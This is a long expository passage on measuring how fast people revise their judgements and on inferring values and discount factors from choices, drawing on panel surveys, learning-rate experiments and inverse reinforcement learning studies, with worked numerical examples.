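To look for changes in how people decided, the researchers fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session, then compared the models' predictions on 10,000 random cases. The predictions matched less closely when the sessions were further apart, but the correlation was only −0.12. The researchers labelled 202 of the 404 participants "model unstable", but this doesn't show how common such change is, because they set the cutoff at the median. The study gives no other figure for the share of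 people whose way of deciding changed.

The researchers also divided participants at the median by how steady their answers were, which produced four groups with three patterns of change:

- The 196 people with steady answers relied more and more on whichever fact mattered most to them. Of these, 147 also had stable models.
- The 55 people with unsteady answers but stable models went on weighing many facts in much the same way.
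- The 153 people who were unstable on both measures kept changing how much importance they gave to different facts.

The evidence for the last pattern is weaker than it looks, because the study measures these changes with a running total. The total can only rise from one session to the next, so only the size of the rise is informative. In the first pattern, people may simplify their decisions because they are tired, or because they have worked out what they think. The researchers argue that an AI system should ignore the effects of tiredness but follow a considered change, and that choices alone can't show which has happened. A fitted δ can't distinguish between the two explanations either.

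Instability also made people harder to predict. The researchers trained a small neural network on 80% of each person's choices and tested it on the rest. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the group that was unstable on both measures than for the group that was stable on both. The gap was 5 points for a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's choices together, though this model did worse for every group. The researchers also trained networks on a single session and tested them on later ones. In three of four such tests, errors for the most unstable group rose significantly with the number of questions since training. For networks trained on the first session, the study's regression implies that this group's error rate rose by roughly 4 points over the next four sessions, compared with 2 points for the most stable group.

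Eight days is too short to set δ for moral views. If a person's views had a half-life of 30 days, only about 18% of any change would have happened by the last session, and that change would be hard to detect among answers that vary this much.

### Over years

Panel surveys ask the same people the same questions every year or two. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used such surveys to separate lasting change from short-lived fluctuation. They took 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which interviewed three groups of American adults three times each, two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. If changes last, a person's second answer should predict her third better than her first does, but if she fluctuates around a settled view, the first two answers should predict the third equally well.

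One question was whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all 257 had merely been fluctuating, about half, or 129, would have kept the new answer at the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey treat the 18 extra people, less than 1% of the sample, as the ones who showed lasting change. That count is probably too low, because some people with a lasting change would also be among the 129. If the others who changed their answer had an even chance of keeping the new one, about 37 people, still only 1.6% of the sample, would need to have made a lasting change for the total to reach 147.

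About 40% of the 183 questions showed no evidence of lasting change. By Kiley and Vaisey's count, lasting change affected less than 1% of people on most questions and no more than 5% on any. In a follow-up, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (2021), Vaisey and Kiley analysed the three groups separately, which gave 536 sets of answers. A model of settled views fitted better in 71% of them and a model of lasting updates in 16%, with the rest inconclusive. The updating model fitted better in all three groups for only three questions, all about behaviour: whether people read a newspaper, went to bars or had a gun at home.

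The sociologist Lersch disagreed with this picture in *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), using surveys that ran for up to 36 years. On 297 of 428 questions, a model that gave each person a straight-line trend fitted better than one that assumed settled views. But the trends were small, averaging about 0.07 standard deviations over ten years, according to Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*. They analysed 609 questions from five countries and found that lasting change typically accounted for 3–8% of the variation in answers, stable differences between people for 55–70%, and measurement error and short-lived fluctuation for the remaining 22–37%. So the two sides disagree less about the size of lasting change than about how much it matters.

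These results fit poorly with the past-experience sum, in which every old influence eventually fades. If people's experiences vary independently around the same average, the formula implies that preferences k steps apart have a correlation of δᵏ. Random errors in the answers lower all these correlations by the same proportion, so dividing the two-step correlation by the one-step correlation gives δ. For example, if the correlation is 0.60 between answers two years apart and 0.57 between answers four years apart, δ is 0.95 per two years, and the half-life is about 27 years. If both correlations are 0.60, δ comes out at 1 and old influences never fade. Settled views roughly follow this pattern, and a model of them needs a permanent personal baseline, which the past-experience sum lacks.

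However, steady answers don't prove that people revise slowly. A man who has had the same friends, job and newspaper for twenty years may give the same answers throughout because nothing has pushed him to change. His δ could be low, but his answers wouldn't show it until his circumstances changed. Evidence on δ therefore has to come from people who have had some reason to revise.

The survey questions about government are an example of this. Kiley and Vaisey report a number that is 0.5 if the two earlier answers predict the third equally well, and 1 if only the more recent one matters. For confidence in the executive branch, it was 0.95 among people whose first two interviews fell before and after Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush, and 0.57 among those interviewed only under Obama. The first group had answered the same question about two different administrations.

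### Differences between topics and people

This evidence suggests that δ should vary by topic. Answers to all six questions on gay rights showed lasting change, at a time when leading politicians were changing their positions on gay marriage. Support for legalising marijuana also grew in those years, but individuals showed little lasting change, and Kiley and Vaisey conclude that the growth came mainly from younger generations replacing older ones. Answers to most questions on gender, race and civil liberties showed no lasting change. Edelmann and colleagues found that lasting change explained 16% of the systematic variation (the part that isn't error or short-lived fluctuation) in confidence in the press, but only 5% in confidence in religious leaders.

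Differences between people are less consistent. Of the 108 questions on which Kiley and Vaisey found some lasting change, 22 showed a clear difference by age. Younger people changed more on most of these, but older people changed more on eight. On more than 80% of the General Social Survey questions, lasting change explained more of the variation among people without a college degree than among graduates. A δ estimated for one group or topic will probably be wrong for another.

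### Sudden changes and variable rates

Psychologists measure how fast people revise their expectations in simple games of chance. If people had one fixed δ, their learning rate, 1 − δ, would be the same in every game.

The same person can revise their judgements at different rates in different settings, even within minutes. *Learning environment-specific learning rates* (Simoens, Verguts and Braem, 2024) describes an experiment in which people switched at random between two imaginary casinos, each with two slot machines. In one casino, the better machine paid out 80% of the time and stayed the better one throughout a block of trials. In the other, it paid out 90% of the time, but the machines swapped roles every 16 to 24 plays. With 36 participants, the probability that learning rates were higher in the changeable casino was about 96%. In a repeat with 51 participants, it was more than 99%.

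The direction of the effect is less certain. *The Impact of Prior Beliefs about Volatility on Adaptive Behavior* reports higher learning rates in a stable setting than in one where the odds reversed. It also reports that people who wrongly expected stability revised their beliefs more slowly when the odds reversed. So the speed of revision can depend on whether people expect change, as well as on whether change occurs. All these rates are per play, with a few seconds between plays, and they concern the chance of a reward, so they can't be converted into a monthly δ for moral views.

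A fixed rate does worst after a sudden change. *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems* illustrates this with an imaginary share whose average price jumps from $10 to $20 after, say, a court ruling. If a trader's estimate follows the past-experience formula with δ = 0.9 per day, and we ignore daily noise, her estimate takes seven days to get halfway to the new price and 22 days to get within a dollar of it. A lower δ would speed this up, but it would also make her estimate react more to random price movements.

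A better rule changes its speed when something surprising happens. In the model that *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment* uses, the learning rate at each step is

α = Ω + (1 − Ω)τ

Here Ω is the probability that a sudden change has just occurred, and τ measures how uncertain the person still is about the current level. Since δ is 1 − α, this is the same as a δ that varies from step to step:

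δ = (1 − Ω)(1 − τ)

With τ = 0.1, δ is 0.89 on an ordinary day when Ω is 0.01. A shock that raises Ω to 0.9 lowers δ to 0.09, so the person discards nearly everything she believed before. People behave somewhat like this. In *Atypical action updating in a dynamic environment associated with adolescent obsessive–compulsive disorder*, participants' learning rates rose after sudden changes. Before the changes, participants with the disorder also had higher rates than the comparison group, which is further evidence against using one rate for everyone.

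### Estimating a half-life

To set δ for a particular person and topic, a researcher has to observe that person's judgements repeatedly, and the intervals should be shorter than the half-life she hopes to measure. If she asks only every six months, a view with a half-life of 30 days will have completed more than 98% of its change by the next interview, and she won't be able to tell it from an overnight change.

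She also needs to measure noise, by asking the same question twice in one session. If the differences between paired ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 7 points, the typical error in a single rating is about 5 points (7 divided by √2). Disguising the repeats, as the kidney researchers did, makes it harder for people to copy their earlier answers. Kiley and Vaisey also warn that taking part in a survey can lead people to form firmer views.

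The researcher then fits three models to each person's judgements:

- **No change:** the judgement stays at one level, *a*, apart from noise.
- **Gradual change:** it moves from *a* towards *b*, and after n steps it is b + (a − b)δⁿ.
- **Sudden change:** it is *a* up to some date and *b* afterwards.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a man rates eating meat at 80 out of 100 and then takes a job on a pig farm. His next six weekly ratings are 71, 63, 57, 51, 47 and 43. A gradual change towards 20 with δ = 0.85 per week fits these almost exactly. But a model with a single jump from 71 to 50 after the third of the seven ratings is typically wrong by only about 6 points, little more than the noise in one rating. Taking two ratings per session would reduce the noise to about 3.5 points and make the gradual pattern easier to see. More weeks would also help, since the gradual model predicts that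 his ratings will keep falling.

The gradual and sudden models have more parameters than the no-change model, so they will always fit at least as well. Kiley and Vaisey therefore used the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters. In the follow-up they treated a difference of less than two points as inconclusive. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* similarly compared how well a no-change model and gradual models fit people's judgements of how often automated advice was right. Some models combine different kinds of change. The one in *Autistic traits foster effective curiosity-driven exploration* follows a gradual drift but can raise its learning rate quickly after a jump. *Widely used bandit tasks elicit diverging belief updating phenotypes in healthy adults* points out that many of the more flexible models still fix in advance how surprise or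 uncertainty affects the speed of revision.

The model should be fitted to each person separately, because a group's average can change gradually even when each person changes suddenly. If a thousand people all rate something at 80, and each week 15% of those who haven't yet changed their minds switch overnight to 20, the group's average will follow the gradual model exactly, with δ = 0.85.

If the sudden model fits best, there is no half-life to convert, and the researcher should record the date of the change instead. If the no-change model fits best, the data give at most a lower limit on the half-life, and only if the person had a reason to change. For example, if new circumstances produce less than a tenth of the expected change in a year, the half-life is more than about 6.6 years.

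### Converting it to delta

When the gradual model fits, rearranging the half-life formula gives

δ = 0.5^(step length / half-life)

with both lengths in the same unit. The pig farmer's half-life is about 30 days, which gives a δ of 0.977 per day or 0.85 per week.

| Half-life | δ per day | δ per week | δ per 30 days | δ per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.977 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.0002 |
| 1 year | 0.998 | 0.987 | 0.945 | 0.50 |
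| 10 years | 0.9998 | 0.9987 | 0.994 | 0.933 |

All the values in a row describe the same speed of revision. The daily values are so close together that rounding can matter. A δ of 0.9998 per day means a half-life of about ten years, but rounding it to 1.00 means that the person never changes.

This is the δ of the past-experience sum, and it doesn't automatically belong in the judgement sum as well. Suppose the hunter's judgement moved gradually from +1 towards −1, with a fraction δ_P of the distance remaining after each month. If δ_J is the patience parameter in the judgement sum, the formula for V becomes

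V = −1 + 2(1 − δ_J)/(1 − δ_Jδ_P)

This is zero when δ_J = 1/(2 − δ_P). If δ_P is 0.9, the sum changes sign at δ_J = 0.909, so using the measured 0.9 for both would give her old and new views almost equal weight. To bring V down to −0.8, close to her settled judgement, δ_J has to be about 0.989, which is a half-life of 63 months, compared with 6.6 months for the revision itself. A researcher who wants the sum to reflect where a person's judgement ends up therefore needs a half-life roughly ten times the measured one. Measuring how fast people revise their judgements can't establish whether the sum should reflect where they end up.

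### Why choices about money don't measure revision

Economists have many estimates of δ from choices between money now and money later, but these don't measure how fast people revise their judgements, because they can change with interest rates. Suppose a woman is indifferent between $100 today and $105 in a year. Her δ for money is 100/105, or 0.952 per year. If this were her speed of revision, her opinions would have a half-life of 14 years. If her bank then starts paying 10% interest, she may ask for $110 to wait a year, since she could get that much by saving the $100. Her δ for money would fall to 0.909 and the supposed half-life to about seven years, even though she revises her opinions no faster than before.

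The two quantities differ because a person choosing between sums of money paid on different dates compares what they are worth to her today. Her choice doesn't show how her views have changed or how they will respond to new experience. It also depends on whether she needs cash and whether she trusts the person offering it.

The one real connection is that a person who expects her tastes to change has a reason to care less about some future rewards. If she thinks there is a 10% chance each year that she will lose interest in opera, a ticket for next year is worth about 10% less to her for that reason alone. Her choices about money are a poor way to detect this, because she can spend it on whatever she likes by then. Even her choices about opera tickets would reveal only the change she expects, which may be quite different from the change that happens.

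## Inferring values from choices, step by step

The pig farmer rated eating meat every week, so his ratings showed directly how fast he was changing his mind. Often a researcher has only a record of what someone chose, and she has to work backwards from it. For the past-experience sum, this takes seven steps:

1. Code the options and experiences as numbers.
2. Write the preference as a formula that contains δ and the unknown value of the experience, u.
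3. Add a rule, such as Boltzmann choice, that turns preferences into choice probabilities.
4. Write the likelihood, which is the probability of the recorded choices for any given u, δ and β.
5. Set priors, which state how plausible each combination of u, δ and β was before anyone saw the choices.
6. Multiply the priors by the likelihood to get the posterior, which states how plausible each combination is now.
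7. Test the result on choices that played no part in the fitting.

### From experience to choice

Suppose a man tastes the same new tea every morning and, on some days, chooses to take home a box of either that tea or his usual one. The researcher codes each choice as 1 for the new tea and 0 for the usual one. She gives every tasting the same unknown value u, which measures how much better or worse the new tea is than the usual one, so the usual tea has a value of zero. Any other zero point would work equally well, because Boltzmann choice depends only on the difference in value between the two options.

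A constant u suits tea, which tastes much the same every day. For a job, the researcher might let the value of each week depend on recorded facts such as the hours worked. In laboratory games she sets the payouts, so she already knows what each experience paid. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) uses the example of a player choosing between two slot machines that pay either 1 or 0. With the payouts known, she only has to estimate δ and β.

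She also has to decide what counts as an experience. In the standard learning model that *Does the reliability of computational models truly improve with hierarchical modeling?* describes, the value of an option changes only when the person chooses it. Without the morning tastings, the man's preference would change only after he drank the tea by choice, and the researcher would have to follow his actual sequence of choices. With them, his preference after t tastings is simply

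Pₜ = u(1 − δᵗ)

This assumes he starts out neutral. Wilson and Collins also start their model at zero for simplicity, but note that the starting value could be estimated too.

Boltzmann choice then gives the log-odds of taking the new tea, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that he takes it divided by the probability that he doesn't:

log-odds = βPₜ = βu(1 − δᵗ)

Log-odds of zero mean an even chance, and positive log-odds mean that he usually takes the new tea.

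One justification for the Boltzmann rule comes from economics, where researchers have long inferred preferences from choices made over time. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a person who always picks what is best for him at that moment can still seem random to a researcher who can't see everything that affects him, such as a sore throat. If these hidden influences follow an extreme value distribution, his choices follow the Boltzmann rule exactly. β is then high when the hidden influences are small compared with the differences in value.

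The justification fails if the hidden influences are systematic. A man who tends to take the box on the left will seem to like whichever tea is there. Wilson and Collins simulated players with a bias towards one side, then fitted models with and without a term for it. Including the term made the estimates of the learning rate (1 − δ) and β much more accurate. They also describe a term for habit. Habit makes people more likely to repeat recent choices, which looks like a growing preference. In the tea study, the researcher can swap the boxes from day to day to offset a side bias, but she can't remove habit so easily.

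### Likelihood, priors and posterior

If the model gives the man a 70% chance of choosing the new tea one day and he chooses it, that day contributes a factor of 0.7 to the likelihood. If he chooses the usual tea instead, the day contributes 0.3. The likelihood is the product of these factors over all the days. In practice, programs add the logarithms of the factors, because a computer may round the product of many numbers below 1 to zero.

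A researcher could stop here and choose the combination with the highest likelihood, but another combination may explain the choices almost as well. The posterior shows when this is the case. Computing the posterior requires priors, and some are common for laboratory games. *Ageing is associated with disrupted reinforcement learning* describes simulated participants whose learning rates were drawn from a nearly flat distribution between 0 and 1, and whose values of β were drawn from a distribution that favours low values but allows high ones.

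A flat prior on δ between 0 and 1 favours short half-lives. It gives a 90% chance that δ is below 0.9, which means a half-life of less than 6.6 steps. This may be reasonable for a game that lasts half an hour. If the steps are days and the subject is someone's religion, the prior nearly rules out the true half-life, which is much longer. A better prior for religion is uniform in the logarithm of the half-life, so that a half-life between one and ten months is as plausible as one between ten and a hundred.

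The prior for βu can be wide and should allow negative values, since the man may dislike the tea. Extending it far beyond ±5 adds little, because at ±5 he already makes the same choice more than 99% of the time.

With only two unknowns, δ and βu, the researcher can try 100 values of each, multiply prior by likelihood for each of the 10,000 combinations, and rescale the results so they add up to 1. With many more unknowns, there are too many combinations to try, so she can instead use a program that searches for the best one. The program may stop at a combination that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so Wilson and Collins advise running the search from many starting points.

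Researchers who study many people can also use data from the whole group to make each person's estimates more stable. *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters* reports that priors and group-based fitting made it easier to recover the right parameters from simulated players. But when real people played the same games on two occasions, the reliability of their learning rates was "poor at best". A δ fitted to a person's choices on one day may therefore be a poor estimate of their δ on another day.

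### Testing the fit

A model with enough parameters can fit any record of choices, so the researcher should hold some choices out and test the fitted model on them. If the preference is changing, the last days are a good choice to hold out, because a model that has learned only the man's average choice rate will predict those days worst. She should also compare her model with simpler ones, including one in which he never learns and one in which he only repeats his past choices.

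However, a model can predict choices well and still fail to reproduce the behaviour it was fitted to. Wilson and Collins describe a simulated player that learned from rewards in a game where the better option sometimes changed. Because the player often repeated choices, a model of pure habit predicted them better than a model that responded to the latest reward. But when the habit model played the game by itself, it could not switch after the better option changed. Wilson and Collins recommend running every fitted model in this way and checking that it reproduces the main patterns in the data.

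They also recommend testing the procedure before collecting any data, by simulating people with known parameters and checking whether it recovers them. In their simulations, each with 1,000 choices between two slot machines, it usually did when β was between 1 and 10 but was less accurate outside that range. These results are a best case, because the simulated players followed the model.

### The tea example in numbers

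The figures in this example follow from the formulas above, not from an experiment. Suppose βu is 2 and δ is 0.9, but the researcher knows neither. After five tastings, the log-odds of taking the new tea are 2 × (1 − 0.9⁵) = 0.82, so the man takes it 69% of the time. After ten tastings, the log-odds are 1.30 and he takes it 79% of the time. In the long run, the log-odds approach 2 and the probability approaches 88%.

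The researcher sees only the choice rates. She converts 69% and 79% back into log-odds of 0.82 and 1.30, and divides the second by the first. The unknown βu cancels out:

(1 − δ¹⁰)/(1 − δ⁵) = 1 + δ⁵

The ratio is 1.59, so δ⁵ is 0.59 and δ is 0.9. Dividing 0.82 by 1 − 0.59 then gives βu = 2.

She can't separate β from u, however much data of this kind she collects. The man may like the tea a lot and choose erratically (u = 4, β = 0.5), or like it a little and choose reliably (u = 0.5, β = 4). In *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models*, van Maanen and Miletić (2020) derived the same result for learning models in general. Differences in how much a reward is worth to people can't be distinguished from differences in β, but the learning rate can still be recovered. They warn that researchers who assume 100 points are worth the same to everyone may report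 differences in how randomly people choose when people actually differ in how much they value the points.

Comparisons within one person are safer. If the man tries a second new tea and his βu for it is 1, he values the first new tea twice as much as the second, measured relative to his usual tea, as long as his β is the same for both.

The result also depends on the assumption that he started neutral. If his preference was already halfway to u before the first tasting, the ratio would be only 1.17, and the researcher would conclude that δ is 0.70. She would mistake the effect of his initial preference for fast learning.

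### The cost of a wrong delta

Suppose the researcher has only the choices made after five tastings. A single choice rate can't determine two unknowns, so she has to assume a δ. The table shows what she would conclude from the same 69% under each assumed δ.

| Assumed δ | Inferred βu | Predicted rate after 10 tastings | Predicted long-run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.85 | 70% | 70% |
| 0.80 | 1.22 | 75% | 77% |
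| 0.90 (true) | 2.00 | 79% | 88% |
| 0.95 | 3.62 | 81% | 97% |
| 0.99 | 16.7 | 83% | over 99% |

If she assumes δ = 0.5, she thinks the man has nearly finished making up his mind, so she treats his moderate preference as close to his final one and estimates βu at less than half its true value. If she assumes δ = 0.99, she thinks he has barely started, so she infers a very large value from even a moderate preference. Every row fits the data from the fifth tasting perfectly, so she can't detect the mistake from those data.

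Nassar and Gold (2013), in *A Healthy Fear of the Unknown*, showed that this can happen with much richer data. They fitted common learning models to simulated choices that also depended on factors the models left out. The models could still pass the usual tests of fit even though their parameter estimates were biased.

Sometimes a researcher has to assume a value for δ. *Removal of reinforcement improves instrumental performance in humans* reports an experiment in which the rewards followed a fixed rule, so a faster learning rate had almost the same effect as more reliable choice, and the researchers could not estimate the two separately. They assumed a learning rate of 0.06 (δ = 0.94) for every participant, then repeated the analysis with six rates between 0.01 and 0.20 to check whether their conclusions depended on that assumption. In the tea example, the same check would show that the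 man likes the new tea at any δ, but that the estimated strength of his liking depends almost entirely on the δ assumed.

### How much data it takes

Suppose the researcher collects 100 choices after five tastings and another 100 after ten, and that 69 of the first set and 79 of the second are for the new tea. Using the best-fitting βu for each δ, this result is about a third as likely with δ = 0.5 as with δ = 0.9, which is weak evidence against δ = 0.5. It is about nine-tenths as likely with δ = 0.99 as with δ = 0.9, but the best-fitting βu is then 14.5 instead of 2. The posterior for δ therefore stays close to the prior.

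Small errors in the choice rates cause large errors in the ratio. For any δ between 0 and 1, the ratio 1 + δ⁵ lies between 1 and 2. With 100 choices at each point, chance alone would put the estimated ratio outside that range in about a third of studies, so no δ would fit exactly. With 10,000 choices at each point, about four in five studies would give a δ between 0.88 and 0.92.

The researcher can estimate δ much more precisely by choosing when to observe. The man's choices after five and ten tastings differ little because he is still changing his mind at both points. If she instead compares five tastings with forty, when he has almost settled, the late choices show roughly what his final preferences are, and the early ones show how much of the change had happened by the fifth tasting. The table gives approximate 95% ranges for δ under both plans.

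| Choices at each point | After 5 and 10 tastings | After 5 and 40 tastings |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Anything from 0 to 1 | 0.77 to 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.79 to 0.99 | 0.87 to 0.92 |
| 10,000 | 0.87 to 0.93 | 0.89 to 0.91 |

About 700 choices at each point under the second plan are as informative as 10,000 under the first, but the second plan requires u to stay the same for forty days. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) applies the same principle to people's planning by calculating in advance which situations would be most informative about how a person plans.

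Even 100 choices are a lot to ask of one man on one day, so researchers usually have to combine data from different people. They must then either assume that everyone has the same δ and βu or model how people differ. Researchers could learn from a month or two of one man's daily choices that he likes the tea and roughly how much, but they would learn little about his δ.

### Working backwards from plans

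The same seven steps apply to the future-consequence sum. The unknowns are now the rewards, and the log-odds of choosing option A over option B are β(Q_A − Q_B), where Q is the discounted sum of expected rewards. The second step takes more work than in the tea example, where the preference was a short formula. The researcher now has to work out how a person would plan under each combination of rewards and δ that she tries. Rawat and Rust point out that this means solving the planning problem repeatedly, which quickly becomes impractical as the number of possible situations grows.

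Inferring preferences from choices can help predict behaviour when conditions are about to change. Denmark has long taxed new cars so heavily that past behaviour gives little direct evidence of what people would do under lower taxes. Rawat and Rust describe a study that inferred Danish car owners' preferences from their choices under the high tax, then simulated their choices under other taxes. It found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher fuel tax could make most people better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions. Rawat and Rust also describe what they believe is the largest published real-world use of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, then used these estimates to improve the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

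Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, argued that a program inferring values from choices should allow for systematic errors in planning, not only random ones. Otherwise, if it watches someone smoke every day, it will conclude that he wants to smoke, even if he wishes he could quit.

The examples take place on a small grid of streets with a vegetarian cafe, two branches of a donut store and a noodle shop. Alice sets off towards the cafe by the shortest route, passes a donut store on the way and goes in. Another branch was closer to her starting point, so her route makes little sense if she wanted a donut all along. Beth takes a longer route to the cafe that avoids the donut store.

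Evans and colleagues explain both routes with hyperbolic discounting. Alice is "naive", meaning she doesn't foresee that her preferences will reverse near the donuts. Beth is "sophisticated", so she expects the temptation and takes a route that avoids it.

A simplified version with invented distances shows how the inference works. Suppose a donut is worth 10, and a reward d steps away has weight 1/(1 + d). At the start, the nearer donut store is 4 steps away, so a donut there has a discounted value of 10/5 = 2. The cafe is 8 steps away, so Alice sets off for it only if a meal there is worth more than 18. At the door of the other donut store, a donut has its full value of 10 and the cafe is still 2 steps away, so she goes in only if the meal is worth less than 30. Her route therefore implies that she values the cafe meal between 1.8 and 3 times as much as a donut, even though she ate the donut.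 If Beth's detour takes 10 steps, the same reasoning puts her value for the meal between 22 and 30.

Geometric weights rule out such reversals, so a researcher who assumed geometric weights would have to attribute Alice's detour to random error or a false belief.

Evans and colleagues used a program to infer several unknowns together: how much the person values each restaurant, her beliefs about which ones are open, whether she discounts and, if so, whether she is naive or sophisticated, how steeply she discounts, and how random her choices are. They started from flat priors within fixed limits and calculated the posterior on a grid of values. From Alice's route, they inferred that she was either naive or choosing very randomly. If the noodle shop was closed, Beth's route could also be explained by her wanting noodles and not knowing it was closed.

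In a third example, someone chooses the donut store twice and the cafe once. The program gave a 59% probability that this person prefers the cafe, because temptation could explain both donut store visits. A version without time inconsistency inferred that the person prefers donuts, and had to treat the cafe visit as random.

The researchers then compared the program with people:

- In the first experiment, 120 people rated explanations of Alice's or Beth's route after seeing earlier trips that suggested a liking for the cafe. They gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation for Alice and avoiding it for Beth.
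- In the second, 31 people explained Alice's route and 40 explained Beth's in their own words, without seeing earlier trips. The program and the participants agreed on the three most likely explanations for each route, but temptation ranked below false beliefs and simple preferences.
- In the third, 50 people saw the three trips, and 54% concluded that the person preferred the cafe.

The last result had a margin of error of 7 percentage points, so it is compatible with an even split. It still shows that people don't simply assume that whatever someone chooses most often is what they value most. More importantly, agreement with human observers doesn't prove that the program is right, since both could misread Alice in the same way. Evans and colleagues listed a better standard and more realistic settings as priorities for further work.

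Later research has extended the approach to other kinds of error. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) concerns biases in what people pay attention to when they plan. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* fits a δ to the choices of language models and also allows for planning only one step ahead, repeating earlier actions and occasional choices unrelated to value. The language models played three games in which their own payoff could conflict with other players' payoffs or with the environment. Estimating preferences and errors together predicted held-out choices better than assuming perfect planning did.

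That study also included a stricter test, predicting choices in a different game. Models fitted to one game kept some predictive power in the others, whereas preferences measured with standard questions about fairness, generosity and the environment did not consistently predict behaviour there. The result concerns language models, but the test would be just as useful for people, because an estimate of what someone values should still hold when the situation changes.

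### Learning how people weigh several values

Evans and colleagues gave each restaurant a single utility, without explaining why a person might prefer one to another. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) instead describes what a person wants as a weighted sum of several named values, such as efficiency and sustainability. In its example, a quick route through a city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and a slightly slower motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. For a driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, the totals are −5.6 and −5.4, so he takes the motorway even though it scores worse on efficiency.

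The program first learns what each value means in a given setting from pairs of action sequences, each pair labelled with a number for how much better one sequence is than the other on that value. It then uses inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to find the weights on these values that explain a particular agent's behaviour. It adjusts the weights until a simulated agent with those weights takes each action in each situation about as often as the real agent does.

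Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested this on simulated agents in two settings. In the first, firefighters weighed professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving lives at all costs). The program recovered all six sets of weights to within about 0.002 and correctly predicted more than 99% of the agents' preferences between random pairs of action sequences.

In the second setting, drivers crossed part of Shanghai's road network, balancing sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The program again reproduced their behaviour almost perfectly and predicted at least 95% of their preferences, but it sometimes got the weights wrong. One driver gave sustainability a weight of 0, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67, but the program estimated 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447. Roads that save time also tend to save fuel, so drivers with different weights can choose the same routes. A planner could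 be seriously misled if they used the estimated weights to predict how this driver would react to a fast road that wasted fuel.

These results are a best case, because the simulated agents followed a weighted sum and the program had access to their exact decision rules, whereas a real observer would see only a limited number of trips. The method also does not estimate δ. It adds up rewards without discounting, over at most 50 actions in the firefighter setting, so if people discounted later rewards, the program could report their impatience as a difference in values.

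A follow-up paper, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026), sorted agents into groups with similar weights. On comparisons kept back for testing, the groups' weights matched their members' preferences 96.8% of the time for 15 simulated firefighters and 90.8% for 28 simulated drivers of a different kind, who balanced reaching their destination against safety and comfort. The drivers had 14 different sets of weights, but the program sorted them into only four to six groups. The researchers chose a discount factor of 0.99 for the drivers because their trips varied greatly in length. They did not estimate it from the drivers' behaviour.

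## What choices cannot reveal

In the tea example, more choices gave a better estimate of δ, but no number of them could separate how much the man liked the tea from how reliably he chose it. A quantity is identifiable if enough data of a given kind would determine its value. Behaviour leaves other quantities unidentifiable too, and some matter more than β. Impatience can look like a low opinion of the later reward, a mistake can look like a goal, and something a person wants only as a means can look like an end. More choices of the same kind do not resolve these confusions, but a different kind of choice or an extra assumption often does.

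### Impatience or low value

Suppose a man takes one jar of honey now instead of two jars in five weeks. He may discount the future steeply, or he may be patient but have little use for a second jar. If two jars are worth exactly twice as much to him as one, then 2δ⁵ must be less than 1, so his weekly discount factor δ is below 0.87. If two jars are worth less than 1.29 times as much to him as one, he would make the same choice at δ = 0.95. Repeating the offer a thousand times would show how reliably he takes the single jar, but it would not distinguish between these explanations.

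Varying the delay separates the two explanations, provided that he discounts geometrically. Let u be the worth of one jar now, v the worth of two jars, and d the delay in weeks. Under Boltzmann choice, the log-odds of taking the two jars are

log-odds = β(vδᵈ − u)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that he takes the two jars 88% of the time when there is no delay, 59% when the delay is five weeks, and 35% when it is ten. The log-odds are 2.00, 0.36 and −0.61, so they fall by 1.64 over the first five weeks and by 0.97 over the next five. Dividing the second fall by the first gives δ⁵ = 0.59, so δ = 0.9. The first fall then gives βv = 4, and the choices without a delay give βu = 2. Two jars are therefore worth twice as much to him as one, and his impatience explains why he takes them less often as the delay grows.

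The same calculation goes wrong if he discounts hyperbolically. With weights of 1/(1 + 0.2d) and the same liking for honey, he would take the two jars 88%, 50% and 34% of the time at the three delays. A researcher who assumed geometric weights would calculate that δ is 0.80 and that two jars are worth three times as much as one. She could not detect the error from these rates, because a model with three unknowns can fit any three rates if the second fall is smaller than the first. A fourth delay would test the assumption, but only if it is long. At 15 weeks her model predicts 29% and the true rate is 27%, a difference that is hard to detect. At 40 weeks it predicts 27% and the true rate is 17%.

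### When the observer knows how someone discounts

Skalse and Abate proved that a deeper problem remains even if the observer knows a person's weights exactly. They studied environments in which every sequence of choices ends within a fixed number of steps, so that hyperbolic sums stay finite. In their example, the reward is −1 for joining a gym, −16 for working out, and +30 for the benefits one step later. A man with hyperbolic weights of 1, ½ and ⅓ values the whole plan at −1 − 8 + 10 = +1, so he wants to join. Once he has joined, the workout is immediate and the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so he wants to go home.

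What he does depends on how he handles this conflict. A resolute man sticks to his original plan and exercises. A naive man, like Alice on her way to the cafe, joins and then goes home. A sophisticated man foresees that he would go home, so he never joins.

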